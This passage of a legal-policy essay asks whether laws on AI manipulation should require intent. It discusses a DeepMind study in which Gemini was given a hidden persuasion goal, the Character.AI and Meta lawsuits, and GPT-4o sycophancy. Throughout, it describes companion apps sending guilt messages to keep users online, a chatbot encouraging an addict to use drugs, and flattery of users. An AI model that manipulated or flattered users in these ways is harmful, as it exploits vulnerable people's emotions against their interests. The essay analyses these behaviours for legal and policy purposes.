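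De Freitas and colleagues show that the tactics have an effect, but not where they came from. They mention developers' instructions, fine-tuning and optimisation as possible sources, and do not know whether the designers were aware of the behaviour. On some of the apps, users create the characters, so a possessive reply might come from a user's script. Under an effects-based rule, the source would not affect whether the company broke the law, though it could affect the penalty. The experiments also measured only an extra minute or so at the end of one paid session, which falls well short of proving harm.

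### Counting tactics and measuring their effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest research project on manipulation by a chatbot, with nine studies of 10,101 people in total in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. One version had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. The other had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or investing a bonus.

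In the conversations about policy, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them, and in 8.8% from the version given only the goal. Yet the more manipulative version was usually no better at changing what people thought or did. Both versions outperformed the cards on most measures for policy and investments, but did worse on health. Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position when it had appealed to guilt or fear. This is only a correlation, and the model may have tried guilt on people who were already resisting.

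The number of guilt messages an app sends is therefore poor evidence of how much they influence people. Counting them may be enough under a law that bans certain outputs, such as New York's, but not under the EU AI Act's ban, which requires a distorted decision. The comparison with the cards does not isolate manipulation, since a chatbot can also persuade people by answering their questions. Comparing the two versions of the model comes closer to isolating it.

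Because Akbulut and colleagues gave the model its goal, their results do not show that training taught it to manipulate. They did not study companionship. People in India responded differently from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

Researchers cannot ethically and deliberately cause the significant harm that the AI Act requires, which is partly why the DeepMind team used small stakes. Evidence of serious harm has to come from real users, and the company holds most of it.

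### Evidence inside the company

In the companion app case, four kinds of record would be especially useful.

| Record | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the reward | Training favoured longer sessions | Whether the app learned to use guilt |
| Experiment logs | Some users stayed 30 minutes longer with the new version | The effect on the 2%, if the company kept only averages |
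| Conversations | Who received guilt messages and how they replied | How long they would have stayed otherwise |
| Complaints | Harm to users, and when the company heard about it | Tactics that users did not notice or resent |

If the company no longer has a control group, it could create one by switching off the guilt messages for a random half of the users the app targets. If that half then used the app less than the other half, this would show that the messages had been keeping users on the app. Such an experiment is easier to defend ethically than one that starts sending guilt messages, but it could underestimate their effect if users had already formed a habit.

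### Who can obtain it

Authorities have considerable power to demand these records, but the rules depend on the type of service and who is asking.

In cross-border consumer cases, the EU's 2017 regulation on consumer protection cooperation lets national authorities demand relevant documents and data, inspect a company's premises and make test purchases. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also lets courts and authorities require a trader to prove its factual claims, and treat as false any claim it does not prove. That would help if the app's maker advertised that the app reduces loneliness, but not if the app only sent a message that makes someone feel guilty. Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the European Commission could investigate widespread violations itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

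Under the AI Act, national authorities can also request documents about the app, and the Commission can test the general-purpose model behind it, with access to the source code if necessary.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers their strongest rights to data. Very large platforms and search engines must explain to regulators how their algorithms work and how they test them. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a regulator have also been able to request internal data to study systemic risks. But a companion app may be too small for these duties to apply, or may not count as a platform.

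In the United States, the FTC can demand documents, data and testimony when it investigates a company. It can also question companies without accusing them of anything, as it has done with chatbot makers. People who sue can usually obtain internal records only after a judge allows their case to proceed, so they must first present a plausible case without those records. American researchers have no general right to such data.

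Users in the EU can request a copy of their personal data, including their conversations, and give it to researchers. Conversations from a few hundred volunteers could reveal a pattern of guilt messages, but not how the volunteers would have behaved without those messages.

None of these powers can produce a record the company never kept. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but a companion app would not usually count as high-risk. Its maker might keep only the 0.6-minute average and delete the data showing which users it came from.

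## Should the law drop intent, and what could take its place?

The law has good reason to require intent before it punishes anyone severely, and in financial markets intent may be the only difference between an honest trade and a dishonest one. The case is much weaker for requiring intent before a company must stop a harmful practice or compensate its victims. Several other rules could replace the intent requirement in those cases, and they differ mainly in how much they pressure a company to look for manipulation before anyone gets hurt.

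### The case for keeping intent

Daniel Fischel and David Ross made the best-known argument about markets in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991). They argued that no outward feature of a real trade makes it manipulative, so any definition has to refer to what the trader wanted. They defined a manipulative trader as one who intends to move the price in some direction, does not believe it would move that way without the trade, and profits only from having moved it.

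Fischel and Ross wanted to end the ban on such trades, though, because they thought courts would too often mistake investment for manipulation. They also thought manipulators would mostly lose money, because buying raises the price they pay and selling lowers the price they receive. That second claim now looks weak. Neil Phillips only had to push the dollar just below 12.50 rand to collect $20 million on an option, and Tsaknaki and colleagues calculated how a trader can profit solely from its own effect on the price. The point about definition has held up better, since an honest investor might have placed the same early orders as Mizuta's software.

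Persuasion raises a similar problem. A doctor may frighten a smoker into quitting, and a companion app may frighten a lonely user into staying online. A law against changing people's behaviour through fear would cover both. The doctor's good intentions are an obvious way to tell them apart, but the law could also do so without looking at intent, because the doctor's warning gives the smoker a true and relevant reason to quit.

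Requiring intent also ties punishment to blame. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1881 that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". Few people would want to imprison an engineer whose model learned to manipulate users in a way nobody had foreseen. Blame matters less when the remedy is a refund or an order to retrain the model, because neither condemns anyone.

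Finally, an intent requirement protects speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state must prove at least recklessness before it can punish someone for making threats. The Court reasoned that people who fear punishment for an honest mistake will also hold back lawful speech. Similarly, if a chatbot's developer has to pay whenever a reply does harm, its cheapest precaution may be to make the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide or drugs with anyone.

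### Does the First Amendment protect a chatbot's replies?

The First Amendment limits how American governments can restrict speech, whether through statutes or court-ordered damages. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the narrowest available means. A ban on flattery, or on replies that make users feel guilty for leaving, would probably face this test.

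The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, so the FTC can act against false advertising without proving intent. That exception would cover the invented claim about a silicone watch case, but it fits poorly with a chatbot that is not selling anything, such as one that encourages a recovering addict to take methamphetamine.

The main case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, rejected that argument, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Courthouse News quotes her as writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". But she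 added "at this stage", which left open whether it is speech, and the Free Speech Center notes that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes.

Critics thought she should have answered it. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI, calls the result unfortunate. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and repeats the company's argument that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. In one such case, from 1991, two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

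Garcia's lawyers replied that a chatbot's output is not speech unless it reflects a human's intent to communicate a message. According to the National Constitution Center, they cited an old case in which a court doubted that Blackie, a talking cat, had free-speech rights. If courts accept this argument, a company that denies liability because nobody intended the chatbot's message would find it harder to claim the message as its own speech. Users' right to receive information could still protect the message, since that right does not depend on who wrote it.

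In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court left room for a similar distinction. It treated a platform's choices about what to show as protected expression when the platform applies its own standards, but it expressly did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' online behavior are also protected. An optimizer trained only on clicks or session length resembles those feeds.

Judge Conway allowed Garcia's product claims only so far as they concerned defects in the app, not ideas or expressions within it. A claim about how a company built and tested its system is therefore safer than one about what the system wrote. When a companion app sends a message that makes a user feel guilty, it is hard to classify the message as either a defect or an expression. A claimant's best argument would be that the company chose to train the app on session length without checking what it had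 learned.

### The case against requiring intent

A customer who pays $12 for an unwanted warranty loses the same amount whether a designer or an optimizer ticked the box. An intent requirement also gives the company a reason not to find out whether its optimizer manipulates customers.

Suppose that before release, the maker of the companion app that learned to send guilt messages sees a one-in-five chance that training has taught the app to manipulate people. A thorough test would cost $200,000. If the app does manipulate people, removing the behaviour would cost the maker $3 million in revenue, and leaving it in would cause $20 million of harm.

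Testing, and fixing the app if necessary, would cost an average of $200,000 + 0.2 × $3 million = $800,000. It would prevent an average of 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million of harm. The test is worth running, but a company that is liable only for intended manipulation saves an average of $800,000 by skipping it.

Ayres and Balkin fear that people could gain immunity by handing such conduct to AI, and these incentives could produce that result without anyone planning it. The doctrine of wilful blindness would not help much here, since it requires a high probability and a one-in-five chance is well short of that.

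### Bans that depend on effects

A legislature could ban a practice because of what it does to people, as New York has done for some chatbot outputs. Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, offers a much broader definition that is "intention-agnostic". AI manipulation is subtle and covert influence that an AI system exerts on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. The definition has six elements:

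1. The user's beliefs, decisions or behaviour change, whether a little or a lot.
2. The change comes mainly from interacting with an AI system.
3. The user is not fully aware of the influence or has not given informed consent to it.
4. It works through subtle mechanisms, such as exploiting biases or emotions, or personalising content.
5. It may build up over repeated interactions.
6. The system can influence many people at once.

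Cheong leaves intent out of the definition because many people shape an AI system. Some write the text it learns from, others train it, another company may adapt it, and users confide in it. The system can be manipulative even if none of them wanted it to be. The definition also excludes fraudsters who use AI to deceive, so it focuses on the cases that intent-based law handles worst.

The definition would cover too much if it were used as a legal ban. A personalised AI tutor that gradually improves a student's essays, without the student noticing why, seems to meet all six elements. The definition does not require harm or impaired judgment, and almost nobody is fully aware of what influences them. It also does not settle which of the contributors should pay.

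However, Cheong does not propose it as a ban. Cheong thinks that eliminating AI manipulation is unrealistic and that liability after the harm comes too late. Cheong's alternatives are review boards modelled on those that approve university experiments on people, and professional ethics rules for AI developers, like those for doctors and lawyers. Cheong also warns that developers could use the First Amendment as a defence, and cites a 2014 case in which a New York court protected Baidu's choice of search results as editorial judgment.

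A narrower ban, such as one on pre-ticked boxes or false booking confirmations, avoids some of these problems, but an optimizer may find a tactic the ban does not cover.

### Negligence and a duty to test

Negligence law would require the app's maker to run the test. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. In the example, the precaution costs $800,000 and the expected harm it would prevent is $4 million. A regulator can also spell out the precautions in advance, as the EU does for trading algorithms and, more loosely, through the safeguards set out in its AI Act guidelines.

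The largest recent test of this approach concerned social media. A 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. sued Meta and Google over harm she said Instagram and YouTube had done to her as a child. Her lawyers based the case on features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and beauty filters because section 230, a 1996 federal statute, protects companies from liability for what their users post. Section 230 would probably protect a chatbot's maker less, because the maker's own model writes the replies.

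In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. According to Fortune (2026), the jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that this was a substantial factor in harming her. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes this as the first time a jury has treated social media apps as defective products, though the finding was strictly one of negligence.

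Mental state became relevant again when the jury considered punitive damages. California allows them for malice, which includes consciously disregarding other people's safety, and the jury found that both companies had acted with malice. The plaintiff's lawyers had shown internal documents about attracting children, including a memo on how often 11-year-olds came back to Instagram, although users had to be at least 13.

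The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection. Meta settled with one plaintiff (*Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026), and Snap then settled with her and another plaintiff (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

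States have won far more money. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety and ordered it to pay $375 million. In August, the judge in the case ordered another $567 million, mostly to fund treatment for young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The same month, Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion and to change its apps. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) note that the company admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement does not resolve thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

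These cases show that negligence claims can succeed without proof that anyone meant to harm a child. They are less informative about emergent manipulation, because people chose to build infinite scrolling and the plaintiffs had documents about what executives knew. If an app learned manipulative tactics by itself, a claimant would have to show that a reasonable company would have discovered them.

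The claimant must also prove that the carelessness caused the injury. K.G.M.'s jury heard that her medical records described abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made causation easier to prove. If a claimant proved that a company had breached certain duties of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

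### Strict liability for defective products

Under strict product liability, a claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but need not prove carelessness. Character.AI's maker argued that its chatbot was software and therefore not a product, but Conway disagreed, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Futurism links that dismissal to the difficulty of proving such a claim for someone who has died, so the dismissal does not show that the lack of intent was decisive.

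Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, before any jury or appeals court had considered her theory. Other judges may disagree with Conway. The judge overseeing the Los Angeles cases had rejected strict product liability in 2023 and allowed only negligence to proceed. Strict liability and negligence can also be similar in practice. In many American states, a claimant who challenges a product's design must prove that a reasonable, safer alternative existed, and to decide that, a jury considers much the same evidence as in a negligence case.

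The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, from 2024, expressly makes software a product and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Member states must adopt national rules by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a later substantial change, including one caused by an AI system's continued learning, can bring a product under the new rules.

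A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If technical complexity makes it too hard for a claimant to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely.

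The main limit is the kind of harm that counts:

| Harm from the AI system | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An addict relapses and is injured after a chatbot's encouragement | Yes, if the chatbot was defective and caused it |
| A user develops a medically recognised depression | Yes, on the same conditions |
| A user feels guilty or spends an extra half hour online | No |
| A customer takes a $150 voucher in place of a $420 refund | No, because a purely financial loss does not count |
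| A customer pays $12 for an unwanted warranty | No, for the same reason |

In most member states, a manufacturer can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. A company's own ignorance of the research therefore does not excuse it. This defence would be weak for a chatbot trained on user ratings, but it might work for a form of pressure that no researcher had imagined.

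The directive may also not cover harm caused by words. Its preamble states that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company could compare its chatbot's replies to the newspaper's advice. The comparison is imperfect, because the chatbot's software generates the advice and its training shaped how it does so, but the court has not yet ruled on this.

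### When the company cannot pay

Liability deters a company only if victims sue and the company has money to pay them. The companion app example shows how quickly this deterrent can disappear.

| Situation | Average cost of skipping the test | Average cost of testing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Only intended manipulation leads to liability | $0 | $800,000 |
| The company pays for all harm | $4 million | $800,000 |
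| The company pays for all harm, but only a tenth of victims sue | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| The company should pay for all harm, but has only $3 million | $600,000 | $800,000 |

In the last two rows, the company saves money by skipping a test that would prevent harm worth five times what the test costs. Most victims may not sue, because many never realise what the app did, and a small company cannot pay more in damages than it has.

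A company that owes more than it can pay may also go bankrupt, which normally pauses lawsuits against it. People with injury claims usually have to share whatever remains after secured lenders are paid. A company that buys the business out of bankruptcy often takes it free of most old claims. A chatbot can therefore stay in use while the people it harmed recover only a fraction of their losses.

Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer has a reason to check the app before covering it. Without such insurance, the law has to require precautions before release, while the company can still pay for them.

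### Limits on what a company may optimize

Legislators could also regulate the rewards used to train AI systems. If an app learned to send guilt-inducing messages because training rewarded longer sessions, a ban on rewarding session length would remove the cause. Regulators could enforce the ban by inspecting how the reward is defined, without reading any conversations. Such a ban is most plausible for apps used by children, because companies have the weakest claim to maximise children's time online.

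California has taken a step in this direction. A 2024 statute restricts "addictive feeds", which recommend posts based on data about the user, for children whose parents have not consented to them. The statute limits the information a system can use without changing the system's target, but a feed that cannot track a teenager's behaviour cannot learn what keeps that teenager watching. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block this part of the statute while a lawsuit against it continued.

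Meta's settlement instead limits what an app can gain from manipulation. Minors will have default daily time limits and an overnight block that only a parent can lift, according to the California Attorney General's Office. Once a teenager reaches the limit, the app can't gain more time by manipulating them, although the system can still use manipulation to keep them there until then. News From The States reports that most of the changes must last at least a decade, and that Meta will tighten the time limits further only if TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable measures. A company that restrains itself alone may lose users to its rivals, which is an argument for a rule that binds them all.

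If the law bans one score, companies can use another. A company that may not reward long sessions could reward users' return the next day, or hearts, and its app might still learn to send guilt messages. Even if training used only harmless scores, managers could compare versions and keep whichever held users longest. An effective ban would therefore have to cover A/B tests and release decisions as well as training. It could also remove useful feedback, since people often come back to a product because it helps them.

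### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers, trustees and financial advisers owe their clients loyalty because clients depend on them and cannot easily check their work. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a similar duty for companies that people trust with their data. Under this duty, a company could not process data or design its products in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

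Someone can breach such a duty without intending harm. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), an investment adviser had bought shares, recommended them to clients without disclosing this, and sold after the price rose. The US Supreme Court held that the regulator did not have to prove that he meant to injure his clients or that they had lost money. His hidden conflict of interest was enough to justify an order requiring him to disclose it.

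The SEC later tried to extend this idea to optimizers. In 2023 it proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers who use predictive software to guide investors' behaviour. They would have had to find any conflict that put the firm's interests first and eliminate or neutralise its effect. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. Firms objected that the rule defined the software so broadly that it could cover ordinary spreadsheets, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025.

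A duty of loyalty would suit the therapy chatbot and the companion app, which invite people to confide in them. It would prohibit using a person's loneliness to extend a session, whatever tactic the system used. It suits the airline's assistant less well, because customers know that a seller's assistant works for the seller. A legislature could still impose a smaller duty on the airline not to exploit distress that customers reveal.

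Lina Khan and David Pozen object, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), that a company that makes money from its users' attention cannot serve them loyally without changing its business, and that its directors also owe duties to shareholders. Supporters of a duty of loyalty might answer that the duty is meant to change the business. A harder problem is deciding what users' best interests are, since someone who wants to talk until three in the morning may resent an app that ends the conversation so they can sleep.

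### What each rule would make a company do

The options differ most in what a company would have to do before release, and again after it sees the first signs of harm.

| Rule | Before release | After the first signs of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Intent required | Avoid choosing manipulative tactics | Stop if the evidence is clear, but otherwise avoid investigating |
| Ban on listed effects or outputs | Test for what is on the list | Block whatever is on the list |
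| Negligence, with duties to test and monitor | Run reasonable tests and keep records | Investigate, and fix what a reasonable company would fix |
| Strict product liability | Test as far as the likely claims justify | Fix defects that could injure someone |
| Limits on optimization | Remove the forbidden score | Nothing more, if the score was already lawful |
| Duty of loyalty | Look for conflicts between the score and users' interests | Put users' interests ahead of revenue |

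OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows why the choice of rule matters. A rule based on intent would have required nothing of OpenAI before the launch, because nobody appears to have wanted a sycophantic model. A duty to test would have required a check for sycophancy. A ban on training with users' thumbs-up ratings would have removed one likely cause of the sycophancy, but also a way to learn which answers people found useful.

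After withdrawing the update, OpenAI restored an earlier version that it knew was sycophantic, partly to keep gains in mathematics and coding. Product liability would have given it a reason to worry about users in mental health crises, though each user would have had to prove that the chatbot caused the crisis. Under a duty of loyalty, OpenAI could have argued that better mathematics also served its users. A duty to monitor would have been more demanding in practice, because the company would have had to find out how many people the flattery was hurting before it could defend that choice.

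Lawsuits can discourage this kind of research. Meta's internal documents helped K.G.M. win punitive damages, and other companies may decide to study their users less. American federal courts partly address this by barring claimants from using a later repair to prove that the product was defective or the company careless. But that rule does not generally protect the study that revealed the problem. A duty to test removes the advantage of ignorance more directly, because a company that hasn't done the study is breaking the law. The duty also applies before release, so it can protect people from a company that will have no money left by the time they sue.
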